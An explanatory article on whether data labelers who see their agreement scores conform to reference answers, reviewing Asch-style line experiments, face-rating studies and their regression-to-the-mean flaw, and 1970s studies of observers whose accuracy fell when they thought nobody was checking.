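# Conformity among data labelers who see their agreement scores

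## What labelers are compared with, and what a rising score can mean

Data labelers conform when the judgments they record move toward the answers used to check them. Labelers are people paid to judge data so that a company or research group can train or test an AI system on the results. They mark whether a photograph contains a pedestrian, whether a comment is abusive, or which of two chatbot replies is better. Because people make mistakes and a few cheat, whoever commissions the labels often compares some of them with a reference answer. A labeler's agreement score is the share of their answers that match, or a statistic based on that share, and some labelers can see their own score.

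How labelers react to seeing their agreement scores matters especially for preference data, the records of which of two or more AI responses people judged better. Developers use these records to train a reward model, which predicts the response people would prefer, and then use the reward model to train another model. A visible score may improve the records by making labelers judge better. It may also lead labelers to predict the reference, the answer they are compared with, and give that prediction instead of the answer they would give alone. Few experiments have tested this on preference labelers. Most of the evidence comes from other people whose judgments were scored, including laboratory subjects, classroom observers, sports judges and essay markers.

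### The working day and the reference answer

A preference labeler reads a user's request and two or more responses to it, chooses between them, and may write a line of explanation. A guideline, which may fit on one screen or run to many pages, sets out what counts as a good response. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that the contractors who review ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI follow a similar routine. They pick a task in a dashboard, read the prompt, summarize what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of responses. One of their guides calls for responses that are helpful, accurate, and "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

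*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report from the Communications Workers of America, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. More than half of those with an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they lacked adequate training for. Workers who are short of time and unsure of the rules have good reason to look for hints about the expected answer.

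The check comes from comparing some of these choices with an answer that somebody else has given. That answer has four common sources:

- **An expert key.** Specialists label a small set of items in advance, and the project manager mixes these gold questions into the ordinary work.
- **The majority.** Several people label the same item, and the manager counts how often each of them departs from the most frequent answer.
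- **A single colleague.** Two people label the same item. A mismatch shows that they differ and leaves open which of them erred.
- **The client's own staff.** The customer who ordered the labels writes the key.

A key that experts fixed in advance doesn't change, whereas the majority answer shifts when the labelers who make it up change their answers. If a client wants labelers to apply its own policy, the client's answer is right by definition, and the labelers' job is to learn to give it. But the client's key can still be wrong in places, because the employee who wrote it may have clicked an answer that doesn't match the policy.

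Any reference can be wrong or ambiguous. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how AI agents persuade and deceive one another, had paid annotators judge the classifications of automatic scorers. The researchers then read 48 cases in which annotators had rejected a classification. Twelve were real scorer errors, and nearly all of the other 36 came from ambiguity in the rubric. For several persuasion techniques, the rubric's examples were broader than its definitions, and the scorer had followed the examples while the annotators had tended to follow the definitions. The annotators were not graded against the scorer, but if they had been, they would have lost points for following the definitions.

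How the score reaches the labeler also varies. On Appen, a commercial labeling platform, workers must first pass a quiz. After that, every page of five to ten items includes one test question, and workers don't know which item it is. According to Appen's *Quality Management*, an answer that differs from the job owner's lowers the worker's accuracy, and a worker who falls below the minimum is removed from the job and all their judgments on it are discarded. Feedback can be quick and specific, since Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* tells job owners to write a reason for each expected answer, and the platform shows this reason to workers who get the question wrong. Other labelers get a weekly report or talk with an expert after each batch. Some hear nothing until they are warned or dismissed, and some never learn that they were scored.

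Among academic datasets, checking annotators' work without telling them the results seems to be the most common practice. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets, of which 314 mentioned human annotation or validation. In 156 of them, the researchers had computed agreement between annotators. Only 28 mentioned control questions, and 24 mentioned giving annotators feedback. These counts cover only what researchers chose to report, and they come from academic conferences, so they are a poor guide to practice inside AI companies.

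### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the plain share of items on which two sets of answers match. It is easy to explain to a labeler and easy to misread, because two people can match often by luck, above all when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the expected match rate if both parties gave each answer as often as they usually do, but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

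Suppose a labeler decides whether each of 100 responses breaks a rule. The reference labels mark 80 as fine and 20 as violations. The labeler's totals are the same, though not always for the same responses. They agree on 72 fine responses and 12 violations, so observed agreement is 84%. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A second labeler who marks everything as fine without reading it matches the reference on 80 responses, only four fewer than the first, but chance agreement is also 80%, so kappa is 0.

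Percent agreement and kappa can move in opposite directions in real data. For the transcripts that two annotators rated, *Inter-Agent Influence* reports 68% agreement and a kappa of 0.27 on one part of the task, and 76% agreement but a kappa of 0.14 on the other. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 56% for the first part and 72% for the second, which accounts for the reversal.

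Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but not for agreement that comes from an informed guess. If the reference favors the longer response in 80 of 100 pairs, a labeler who notices this can match it 80% of the time by always picking the longer response, without reading either. When the pairs are shown in random left-right order, left and right are equally common, so chance agreement is 50% and the labeler's kappa is 0.6, higher than that of the conscientious rule-checker above.

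How much agreement is desirable depends on the raters' role. Winsteps' *Inter-rater and intra-rater Reliability*, a help page for software that analyzes ratings, distinguishes raters who should work like "rating machines", giving identical ratings under identical conditions, from raters who should work as independent experts and are expected to differ. For independent experts, the software calculates an expected rate of exact agreement. Trained raters normally agree somewhat more often than this, but a much higher rate suggests that they are not judging independently and may be under pressure to agree. In the page's worked example, three senior scientists rate seven junior ones on five traits. When the analyst leaves out one of the three, the remaining two agree on 51.4% of ratings, while the model predicts 25.9%. The two evidently share something, but one can't tell from the percentages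 whether it is a sound understanding of the traits or a common prejudice.

### Two kinds of influence

Psychologists commonly distinguish two reasons why people move toward other people's answers. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) defines informational influence as an influence to accept what one learns from another person "as evidence about reality". It defines normative influence as an influence to conform to another's positive expectations, meaning those whose fulfillment brings good feeling and whose disappointment brings alienation. For paid work, the definition of normative influence needs to cover money as well as approval. An encyclopedia entry, *Compliance and Conformity*, links normative influence to the older term compliance, which covers conforming, with or without belief, to gain rewards or avoid punishments.

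A labeler who misses a gold question and reads the explanation may conclude that they had misunderstood the rule, which is informational influence. Or they may think the explanation is silly but resolve to give that answer next time because they need the money, which is normative influence. The next label is the same in both cases. Deutsch and Gerard noted that the two kinds of influence commonly occur together, and that people can voice agreement with things they disbelieve.

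The second sort of pressure on labelers is fairly well documented. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and concluded that the threat of non-payment pushes workers in the Global South to suppress their own cultural judgments and guess "what the requester wants". A review like this is not designed to measure how many labels the pressure changes. How much a worker gains by guessing also depends on the payment rule.

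### Four explanations of the same rise

Suppose a labeler's agreement score rises from 70% to 85% in a month. The most favorable explanation is that the early misses came from misreading a rule in the guideline, the feedback corrected the misreading, and the labeler now applies the rule correctly to items nobody has discussed.

A score may also rise because a labeler who already knew the rules is now taking more care. Seeing the score reminds the labeler that somebody is looking, so they read both responses to the end and check a date that looks odd.

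A labeler who is predicting the reference has also learned something, but about the checker. After thirty misses with explanations, the labeler can form a fair idea of the job owner's taste, for example that the owner prefers long answers, dislikes jokes and never marks an answer down for a disclaimer. The labeler then records whichever response seems likely to match the reference. This need not be cynical, since someone who is unsure which of two answers is better may see the likely reference as the sensible way to break the tie.

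The remaining possibility is that the whole group has drifted in the same direction. Rater drift is a change over time in how a rater applies the same scale or code. Labelers who discuss hard cases may settle on a shared habit, such as treating any mention of medication as medical advice. Each labeler's agreement with the majority then rises because the majority has the same habit. Their agreement with an expert's key would not rise, and might fall, unless the expert had drifted with them.

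All four produce the same result, a longer run of matches, and nobody can tell the cause from the run alone. Klie and colleagues point out that agreement shows a process is reliable, which is necessary for good labels but doesn't guarantee them. They also warn about bonuses for hitting quality targets, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A team's average is even harder to interpret than one person's score, because it goes up when the platform removes low scorers, even if no labeler has changed.

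### Three tests

An outside criterion is a standard of correctness that does not depend on the answers labelers saw or on those used to score them. For a transcription, it might be the speaker's script. *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, a post on a company's engineering blog, shows why one is needed with the example of three people who all mishear the same muffled word, agree perfectly, and are all wrong. The criterion is most useful where it contradicts the reference. A labeler who predicts highly accurate reference answers will usually be right, so only the items where the reference is wrong can show whether the labeler is predicting the reference or judging the item.

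A covert check measures agreement without the labeler's knowledge. *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (1973) compared observers of disruptive behavior with an assessor they knew about and one they didn't know about. The observers agreed more with the known assessor, and their agreement with both dropped substantially when they were unaware of any check. More care alone would not obviously explain why they matched one assessor better than the other. The hidden gold questions on a labeling platform are a weaker check, because workers know that every page contains one, and a worker who predicts the reference answer on every item will pass them all.

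Another test is whether the change lasts after labelers stop seeing the score. According to OpenTextBC's textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally produces private acceptance, a real and lasting change of opinion. Labels that revert when the scoring stops therefore suggest care or compliance. This is the least decisive of the tests, since people forget rules and habits of guessing can persist. Taplin and Reid, in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, found that observers' reliability fell between training and data collection, whatever the experimenters had told them about checks.

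In pure form, the explanations lead to these expectations:

| Explanation | Where the reference is wrong | During a covert check | After the score stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the guideline | Labeler departs from it | Agreement holds | Change mostly lasts |
| Taking more care | Labeler departs from it | Agreement falls | Change fades |
| Predicting the reference | Labeler follows it | Agreement falls | Change usually fades |
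| Drifted with colleagues | Labeler shares the majority's error | Agreement holds | Change lasts for a time |

An outside criterion and a covert check together would distinguish all four, provided the guideline is sound. Labelers will often be doing two or three of these things at once, and few studies apply both tests to the same people.

### Addresses and poems

Whether labels can be checked against an outside criterion depends on the item. For "Is this the shop's correct address?", someone can telephone the shop. If the key is out of date, a labeler who gives the new address is right, even though the answer lowers their score. No such check exists for "Which of these two poems is better?" The reference is the choice of one or more other readers, and a rising score means that the labeler's choices have come to resemble theirs. A guideline can add requirements that can be checked, such as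 that the poem must rhyme or mention the sea, and a labeler can get those wrong. When both poems meet every requirement, a covert check can still reveal whether the labeler chooses differently when unobserved, but no test can show that either choice was a mistake.

Preference labeling mixes judgments that labelers can check against a source with judgments they can't. OpenAI's reviewers judge both whether a response is accurate, which they can often look up, and how warm it is. A single overall rating may combine the two.

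The two sorts of item are also harder to separate than the examples suggest. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, point out that people disagree even on tasks that look factual, such as whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". Sometimes the instructions are too vague to determine one answer, and sometimes reasonable people understand them perfectly and still disagree. One remedy they discuss is to check labelers only on items where no reasonable disagreement could occur. For subjective questions, Appen advises accepting more than one answer, so that a worker can pass by calling a tweet either "Slightly Positive" or "Highly Positive". Labelers gain less from guessing under either measure, but someone still has to decide which disagreements are reasonable.

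## Laboratory subjects judging lines and faces

In laboratory experiments on conformity, the experimenter controls the other people's answers and can make them wrong on purpose. If a subject then gives the same wrong answer, better judgment can't be the reason. In the earliest of these experiments, people judged the length of lines in front of a group. In a later series, they rated faces on a screen, and a number showed how far each rating was from the group's. That number is the closest laboratory equivalent of an agreement score, although most of the subjects were students and none risked losing a job over their answers.

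### Lines judged aloud

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a standard line. Each subject sat among people who posed as fellow students but worked for the experimenter. Everyone answered aloud in turn, and the subject, who sat near the end, heard most of the others first. On the critical trials, all the others named the same wrong line. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) describes two versions of the task. The first had 12 trials, 7 of them critical, and the second had 18, 12 of them critical. The majority usually numbered about eight, though Asch's own accounts vary. In the second version the wrong line was off by at least three-quarters of an inch, and people who did the task without a false majority made virtually no errors.

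*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that 123 subjects faced with a false majority gave the wrong answer on 36.8% of critical trials. Subjects differed a great deal, and about a quarter never followed the majority.

Asch then varied the number of people opposing the subject. One or two had very little effect, three had a large one, and adding more made no further difference. Later researchers dispute the last point and fit curves in which the effect keeps growing for a while. When one member of the group gave the correct answers, subjects erred only about a quarter as often as they did against a unanimous majority. A labeler who sees only that an answer missed the majority can't tell whether the split was four to one or three to two, so having an ally may not help.

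Asch also let some subjects write their answers while the others went on speaking aloud. Errors fell sharply, though not to zero. At least some of the subjects who answered aloud must therefore have known the right line and named another, a fairly pure case of normative influence. The remaining errors are harder to explain. The subjects who wrote their answers may have doubted their own eyes, or they may have cared what the experimenter thought, since the experimenter still read the answers.

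### Answering out of sight, and for money

Deutsch and Gerard tested variations of Asch's task in 1955. They put some subjects in separate booths, where nobody in the group could tell who had given which answer. These subjects still followed the majority, but less than subjects who sat face to face with it. Other subjects in booths belonged to groups that could win a prize for making the fewest errors. They followed the majority more than booth subjects with no prize to win, even though each wrong answer added to their group's errors. Subjects who had written down their own answer before seeing anyone else's followed the majority much less.

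The result for subjects who wrote their answers first matters for labelers, because a labeler normally submits an answer before seeing the reference answer. The agreement score can therefore only influence later items, or the same item if the labeler sees it again.

Bond and Smith's meta-analysis statistically pools 133 experiments that used Asch's lines, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it tended to be higher in countries where surveys found people placing group goals above personal ones. A single conformity rate is therefore unlikely to hold for a workforce spread over several continents. The meta-analysis gives less reason than Deutsch and Gerard's booth experiment to expect anonymity to reduce conformity. Zaki, Schirmer and Mitchell (2011), in *Social Influence Modulates the Neural Computation of Value*, cite it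 as finding no difference between people who answered publicly and people who answered anonymously. That comparison is mostly between studies that also differed in other ways, so Deutsch and Gerard's direct comparison is probably the better guide to whether an audience matters. People still conformed without an audience in both the meta-analysis and the booth experiment.

Franzen and Mader repeated the line task in Bern in 2021 with 210 students and analyzed the results of 202. Five confederates sat with each subject and gave the wrong answer on six of ten trials. On those six trials, subjects who received only a flat fee of 20 Swiss francs erred 33% of the time, close to Asch's figure. Subjects who also received a franc for each correct answer erred 25% of the time.

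Other experiments with money have produced conflicting results, and Franzen and Mader call the evidence inconclusive. In one that they review, Baron and colleagues offered $20 to the most accurate participants in an eyewitness task. The money cut conforming errors by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased conformity when it was hard. In a study by Bhanot and Williamson, 391 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, answered trivia questions while seeing the most popular answer. Payments of up to $3 for a correct answer made people choose the popular answer more often.

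The difficulty of the items may explain much of the disagreement. Someone who can see which line is longer loses money by going along with a group that is wrong. But on a trivia question they can't answer, they are better off choosing the popular answer, which is more likely to be right than a guess, especially when more money is at stake. However, Baron's sample was small, and the question remains unsettled.

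All these experiments paid subjects for correct answers. A labeler whose pay depends on an agreement score is paid for matching the reference, even when the reference is wrong. If a platform used the false majority in Bern as its reference, the franc that subjects there earned for resisting the majority would go to those who gave in. The Bern result therefore doesn't show that paying labelers by their scores would reduce conformity, and when the reference is wrong, such pay could well increase it.

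### The gap to the group

Asch's subjects heard the others' answers before giving their own. Klucharev, Hytönen and colleagues (2009) reversed this order in *Reinforcement Learning Signal Predicts Social Conformity*. Their subjects, Dutch women lying in a brain scanner, judged first and then learned how far they were from the group. *An fMRI study on the neural correlates of social conformity*, a later adaptation, reports that these women believed the group rating came from average European women in Milan and Paris.

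A follow-up by Klucharev, Munneke and colleagues (2011), in *Downregulation of the Posterior Medial Frontal Cortex Prevents Social Conformity*, used the same task outside the scanner with 49 women, all students. It went as follows:

1. The subject saw a photograph of a woman's face for two seconds and rated its attractiveness from 1 to 8. A blue frame marked her rating on the scale.
2. Three to five seconds later, a green frame marked what she took to be the average rating of 200 students at her university. A number above the scale gave the gap between the two ratings.
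3. She did this for 222 faces. A computer had invented the group ratings. A third of them matched hers, and the rest were two or three points higher or lower.
4. Twenty minutes afterward, without warning, she rated all the faces again in a new order, with no group ratings in sight.

Some of the women had first received magnetic stimulation meant to reduce activity in part of the frontal cortex. Among those who received sham stimulation, ratings fell by an average of 0.55 points when the group's rating had been lower than their own, fell by 0.18 when it had been the same, and rose by 0.20 when it had been higher. Relative to the faces on which the group agreed, ratings therefore shifted 0.37 points down or 0.38 up. Gaps of three points produced larger shifts than gaps of two, but in both cases the women moved about 15% of the way to the group's rating.

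Participants may have adopted the group's view or only tried to predict it. None of them reported trying to guess the group ratings, and they had little reason to, since the second session offered neither a score nor a reward for matching. People don't always know or admit what they are doing, but the result suggests that seeing a gap between their own rating and the group's can change people's judgments of taste even when they gain nothing by changing them.

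The researchers explained the shift as a form of learning from error. In theories of reinforcement learning, a prediction error is the difference between the expected and actual outcomes, and the learner uses it to adjust the next choice. According to the review *The neuroscience of social conformity*, when a subject in the 2009 experiment disagreed with the group, activity rose in a region of the frontal cortex involved in processing conflict and fell in a region associated with the expectation of reward. The stronger the signal, the more likely the subject was to move toward the group later. *ERP correlates of social conformity in a line judgment task* reported a related pattern. People chose a line, saw the group's choices and could then choose again, and a brain response to disagreement was stronger on the trials where they changed their minds.

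Signals that accompany a shift may not cause it, so the 2011 experiment used stimulation. Stimulation reduced the shift to between 0.20 and 0.24 points, which is reasonable evidence that the frontal region plays some part in conforming. It is much less certain that agreement works as a reward. The researchers noted that they could not fit a standard learning model to their data, because each face appeared only twice and the feedback followed no pattern.

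*Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity* (2026) tested the reward idea more directly, with groups of people making economic choices together in real time. If agreement is rewarding, neutral images shown alongside it should become more appealing, just as images shown alongside winnings do. Participants conformed, but only the money made the images more appealing. The results fit a simpler explanation, that people copy what others do, though they don't rule out some role for social reward. The dispute matters less for labelers because agreement already earns them money on many platforms.

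### Ratings that move by themselves

The face experiments have a flaw: regression to the mean can make people appear to conform even if they have never seen a group rating. An unusually high or low measurement tends to be followed by one nearer the average.

Suppose a subject would give each of 300 faces an average rating of 5 over many viewings. Individual ratings vary, so in the first session 100 faces get a 3, 100 get a 5 and 100 get a 7. For each face, the computer then invents a group rating three points away from the subject's. The scale runs from 1 to 8, so every 7 gets a lower group rating and every 3 gets a higher one. A 5 can get either, and the computer splits the 5s evenly. In the second session the subject's ratings vary again around the same average of 5.

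| Invented group rating | First ratings | First average | Second average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 100 threes, 50 fives | 3.67 | 5.00 | +1.33 |
| Lower | 100 sevens, 50 fives | 6.33 | 5.00 | −1.33 |

The subject seems to have moved a long way toward the group, and would have done so with eyes shut whenever the group rating appeared. (The wobble here is much larger than in real ratings, which makes the effect easier to see.)

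Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, told 13 students that a group rating was on the screen but that they would not be able to see it. The computer generated group ratings as usual but never displayed them. When Yu and Chen analyzed the data the way Klucharev and colleagues had analyzed theirs, they found strong "conformity" to ratings that nobody had seen. The effect disappeared once they took the students' first ratings into account.

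One remedy is to compare only faces that received the same first rating. In the example, this means keeping the 5s, which average 5 again in the second session whether the group rating was higher or lower. Zaki and colleagues had already done this in 2011. Before matching, first ratings on a seven-point scale averaged 4.34 for faces that peers rated lower than the subject did, and 2.82 for faces that peers rated higher. Among matched faces, their 14 male subjects raised their ratings by 0.10 after a higher peer rating and lowered them by 0.33 after a lower one. The sample is small, but regression to the mean does not plausibly explain that difference. Another remedy is to add the first rating to the statistical model, which then estimates the effect of the gap between the subject's and the group's ratings among faces with the same first rating.

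A control group is better still, because it measures the regression toward the mean directly. Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, had 54 women rate 180 faces twice and showed group ratings to only half of them. Women who saw no group ratings scored a face 0.37 points lower in the second session, on average, for each point they had first rated it above their own average. The researchers subtracted this expected drift from the other women's ratings. Their measure of conformity, based on the correlation between a woman's initial gap from the group rating and her later change, fell from 0.235 to 0.100, which was still clearly above zero.

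The shifts of 0.37 and 0.38 points in the 2011 experiment are therefore probably too large. Klucharev and colleagues found no difference in first ratings between faces on which the group agreed and faces on which it disagreed, but that check combined the faces the group rated higher with those it rated lower, and the problem is the difference in first ratings between those two sets. The effect of the stimulation is more reliable, since regression to the mean should occur with or without it. Stimulated women gave slightly fewer extreme ratings, which would leave less room for regression, but the effect remained after the researchers allowed for this.

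Agreement scores also regress toward the mean. If a manager shows scores only to the labelers who had the worst week, most of them will do better the next week even if they never open the message, because some of their misses came from bad luck or an unusually hard batch. To measure the effect of seeing the score, the manager would need to compare them with equally low scorers who did not see theirs.

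### Three days

Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014), in *Conformity to the opinions of other people*, used the face task to test how long the shift lasts. Chinese students rated 280 faces on an eight-point scale and saw a supposed average from 200 other students, which matched their own rating a quarter of the time. They rated the faces again one day, three days, seven days or three months later. *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*, a press release from the journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, reports a shift toward the group after one day and after three, but no evidence of one after seven days or three months. The researchers controlled for regression to the mean.

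Subjects seem unlikely to have kept up a polite pretense about a stranger's face for three days, particularly when nobody had told them the question would come up again. Yu took the result as a real but short-lived change in private opinion. It may also be ordinary forgetting. A subject who half remembers on Wednesday that others liked a face may let that influence the rating, then have forgotten it by the following Monday. Either way, the subjects saw each group rating once, for a few seconds. A labeler who sees a score every day for a year is influenced again before the previous effect has faded, and we can't tell from the experiment how long the effect of that repetition would last.

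### A labeler at the same screen

In the face task, as in preference labeling, the subject makes a long series of quick judgments, nobody else in the group is watching, and feedback comes after the answer. There is also no correct answer to look up, whether the question is how attractive a face is or which of two poems is better. Opinions don't seem to be less open to influence than facts. When Franzen and Mader's confederates answered political questions, 72% of subjects agreed that Swiss trade unions should have more power if the group had said yes, and 29% if it had said no. The average difference over five such questions was 38 percentage points, though these subjects answered aloud in front of the group.

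The source of the reference answers may not matter much. In *In-group Social Conformity Updates the Neural Representation of Facial Attractiveness* (2023), people moved their ratings toward those of both their own group and outsiders. The feedback may not need to be social either. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists two Russian experiments by Ivanchei and colleagues in which people learned to judge the attractiveness of photographs equally well with and without a social context. If so, a platform that only marks an answer "incorrect" could have much the same effect as the opinion of 200 students.

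The comparison with labelers fits poorly on anonymity. Deutsch and Gerard's booths hid subjects from the group, whose good opinion was most of what they stood to lose. Labelers may be strangers to one another, but the company that pays them still knows who they are. They have less to fear from colleagues than from the score on their account, and working alone at home does not hide their answers from the company.

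The feedback in Klucharev's study also differed from a labeler's, because the group ratings were higher or lower at random and subjects had no pattern to learn. Reference answers usually follow a pattern, and a labeler has hundreds of chances to notice it and may be paid for doing so. The laboratory shift of a fraction of a point is a poor estimate of what might happen under those conditions, and if anything is likely too low.

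The laboratory subjects rated the same faces twice, whereas most of a labeler's items are new, so remembering the group's answer to one item doesn't help with the others. A score can change a labeler's later work only if the labeler carries over something more general, such as a rule, a standard or a hunch about the checker. Ivanchei and colleagues found that feedback changed people's internal criteria for attractiveness as well as the answers they gave. But their two experiments had 88 and 85 participants, which is a modest basis for expecting the same of people who compare chatbot replies for a living.

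## Behavioral observers who knew they were being checked

In the 1970s, psychologists who studied disruptive pupils and troubled families hired observers, most of them students, to watch for hours and count behaviors. This work is closer to a labeler's than rating faces in a laboratory is, because the observers followed a written guideline, judged new material every day, and knew that somebody would compare at least some of their records with a reference answer. A few research groups began to doubt that the agreement they reported for checked sessions also held for unchecked ones, and tested this by deceiving their own observers. None of these observers labeled data for AI, so the results apply to labelers only by analogy.

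### When a yawn counts as disruption

An observer works from a behavior code, a list of categories with a definition and a symbol for each. *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability* (Wildman, 1974) reprints the O'Leary code for classroom disruption. Its nine categories include leaving one's chair, making a noise and touching other people's property. The observer watches one child for 20 seconds, then has 10 seconds to note every category that occurred. The definitions are detailed but still call for judgment. A yawn or an "operant" cough counts as vocalization, but an automatic cough doesn't. Twiddling a pencil counts as playing only if it seems incompatible with learning.

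Coding schemes for family life had more categories. John Reid, who started this line of experiments, used 21 for what a person did, such as hugging, crying or yelling, and 12 for how others reacted.

The agreement rate depends heavily on which intervals one counts. Suppose two observers each record a noise in 10 of 100 intervals, and only 5 of those intervals are the same. They agree on 90% of all intervals, mostly because neither recorded a noise in 85 of them. They agree on only 33% of the 15 intervals in which at least one of them recorded a noise. Kappa for all 100 intervals is 0.44. Wildman (1977), in *The Effect of Bias Instructions on the Judgments and Interobserver Agreements*, put the usual standard at 75% to 85% and noted that some published figures passed 75% only because the researchers had counted the empty intervals.

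### When the checks seemed to stop

Reid's first experiment appeared in 1970 as *Reliability assessment of observation data*. The observers learned the 33-category code in a median of six hours. During training, they knew that Reid was comparing their records with a reference coding of the same behavior. Reid then led them to believe that nobody could check their accuracy any longer, but kept checking it. Every observer's accuracy fell. Taplin and Reid report an average drop of 25 percentage points from the end of training to the first day of covert checks.

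Reid and DeMaster, in *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data* (1972), repeated the test with live observation of 15 preschoolers at free play. Two student assistants trained for three weeks, until they agreed on at least 80% of entries for three days running. The experimenters then told them they would now watch different children, so their agreement could not be checked. In fact, both watched the same child for the last three of their ten observations each day. They agreed on 82% of entries on the last day of training, 27% on the first day of covert checks, and between 23% and 42% over the next nine days.

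Taplin and Reid's experiment is a better guide to the usual size of the drop than a single pair of observers, because it used 18 paid undergraduates. Taplin and Reid filmed three mothers and four children in a living room. Two graduate students separately coded each five-minute segment, then replayed the tape until they agreed on a coding to use as the criterion. In training, an experimenter stopped the tape at difficult passages, discussed mistakes, and gave each observer her score at the end of the session. Training ended when the observer had averaged at least 70% for two days in a row.

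The experimenters then told all the observers that the remaining segments were still uncoded, which was untrue, and gave each third of them a different account of the checks to come:

- **No check.** Nobody would monitor their agreement again.
- **Random check.** An experimenter would later check about 20% of their sheets, chosen at random.
- **Spot check.** There would be checks on certain days, and the observers would know which.

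Average agreement fell from 81% in the last training session to 65% in the next session, and the three groups did not differ significantly. The random-check group was in roughly the same position as a labeler who knows that any item may be a gold question, and the prospect of a check did not visibly help. But the experimenters threatened no penalty, and the results would come only after the work was over. A labeler who may lose the job over a missed gold question has much more reason to stay alert. With six observers in each group, a modest benefit could also easily have gone unnoticed.

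When the checks ended after training, the observers also stopped getting corrections and scores, and they moved on to new stretches of tape. Agreement was lower on segments with more varied behavior (the correlation was −0.52), and everyone watched the segments in the order they were filmed, so some of the drop may have come from harder material.

### Sheets marked "to be checked"

The spot-check group gives a cleaner comparison. In the third and sixth sessions after training, these observers knew that someone would check their work, and they wrote "to be checked" at the top of every sheet. They got no corrections or scores on those days either, but their agreement was significantly higher than in the sessions just before and after. The other two groups showed no such peaks.

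Reid and DeMaster had already found a stronger version of this pattern with two more pairs in the preschool. Agreement averaged 76% and 72% on the two announced days and between 57% and 66% on the covert ones. On the seventh day of covert checks, the four observers, who were all taking the same psychology course, happened to hear a lecture that described Reid's 1970 experiment at length. DeMaster, the teaching assistant, noticed that they looked surprised. Their agreement came close to the training standard that day and dropped again the next. Suspecting a check seems to have raised agreement about as much as an announcement did, and for about as long.

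Studies of people who record their own behavior have had mixed results. In an experiment by Lipinski and Nelson, students counted how often they touched their faces. The reliability of their counts, measured against independent observers, was 0.86 when the students knew about the comparison and 0.52 when they did not. Black (1974), in *The Effect of Feedback on the Reliability of Self-Recording*, cites these figures but found no significant difference between aware and unaware students in a similar study, or between three kinds of feedback. Black had only seven students in each feedback group, so the study is weak evidence that no difference exists.

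Together, the experiments make it very likely that people match a reference better when they know someone is checking, but they don't show why. An observer who expects a check may watch the child more closely. She may also try to remember how her trainer would code an ambiguous cough. Either would make her agreement higher on announced days than on covert ones. The experiments can't separate these explanations because each compared the observers with only one reference, and never with one that was known to be wrong.

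One result suggests that care was not the only factor. A professor and two graduate students each trained six of Taplin and Reid's observers. The professor's observers agreed with the criterion less than the others did, both in training and afterward. Taplin and Reid suggested that the professor, who had run the first study of the effect, might somehow have conveyed an expectation that agreement would fall. A simpler explanation is that the graduate students had written the criterion. Their trainees may have picked up the habits of interpretation they used to write it, while the professor's trainees picked up the professor's habits. Because the experiment included only one professor, it can't show which explanation is right.

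### Two assessors with different rules

Romanczyk, Kent, Diament and O'Leary designed the experiment that comes closest to separating care from conformity. In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data*, two assessors recorded the same disruptive behavior as the observers, each using a different version of the code. According to Wildman, the assessors deliberately scored four of the nine categories differently from each other. The observers knew about only one assessor during overt checks and neither during covert checks.

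In an invented example, one assessor counts a yawn as vocalization and the other does not. An observer who is merely paying more attention will notice more yawns, but that gives her no reason to record them for the first assessor and omit them for the second. If her records change depending on which assessor is named, she is adjusting to that person's rules.

The observers agreed more with the known assessor, and Wildman reports that they also changed how they recorded the four altered categories to suit whichever assessor they expected. This is the best evidence in the series that people who know who will score them give the answers that scorer would give.

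The same experiment also suggests that the observers took less care when they didn't know they were being checked. During covert checks, when agreement with both assessors dropped, the observers consistently recorded less disruptive behavior than either assessor did. Less careful watching could explain this, though the observers might instead have become stricter about what counted. Taplin and Reid, citing a 1971 conference version of the study, describe the drop from overt to covert checks as greater than the 25 points in Reid's experiment. Romanczyk's observers had at least three months' training and experience, and their code had 9 categories compared with Reid's 33, so inexperience and complicated codes can't fully explain the drops.

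Whether the observers were doing anything wrong is less clear. Someone who believes the assessor has the authority to define vocalization is right to follow the assessor, just as a labeler is right to apply the client's policy. But these observers had two assessors who contradicted each other, and they followed whichever one was going to score them. If they had changed their minds about what vocalization means, their records should have changed for both assessors. A labeler who moves between clients with different guidelines should switch as the observers did, but switching is a problem when the guideline is the same and only the checker has changed.

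### Partners who come to agree

In many studies, each observer was checked against a partner. Wildman's 1974 experiment shows how a pair can develop its own interpretation of a code. Sixteen students worked in eight pairs with the O'Leary code. A graduate student trained four pairs and settled every question about the code, while the other four discussed their questions and set their own standard. Wildman then measured agreement within pairs and between members of different pairs who had been trained the same way.

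Agreement averaged 70% within pairs and 62% between pairs. It averaged 68% when the observers knew about the check and 64% when they didn't. Both differences were statistically significant, though much smaller than the drops in Reid's experiments. Wildman concluded that observers conform more to their partner's standards than to those of the rest of their group. Knowing about a check also seemed to raise agreement more within pairs than between them, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. One would expect such a difference if observers were adjusting to the partner about to serve as their reference.

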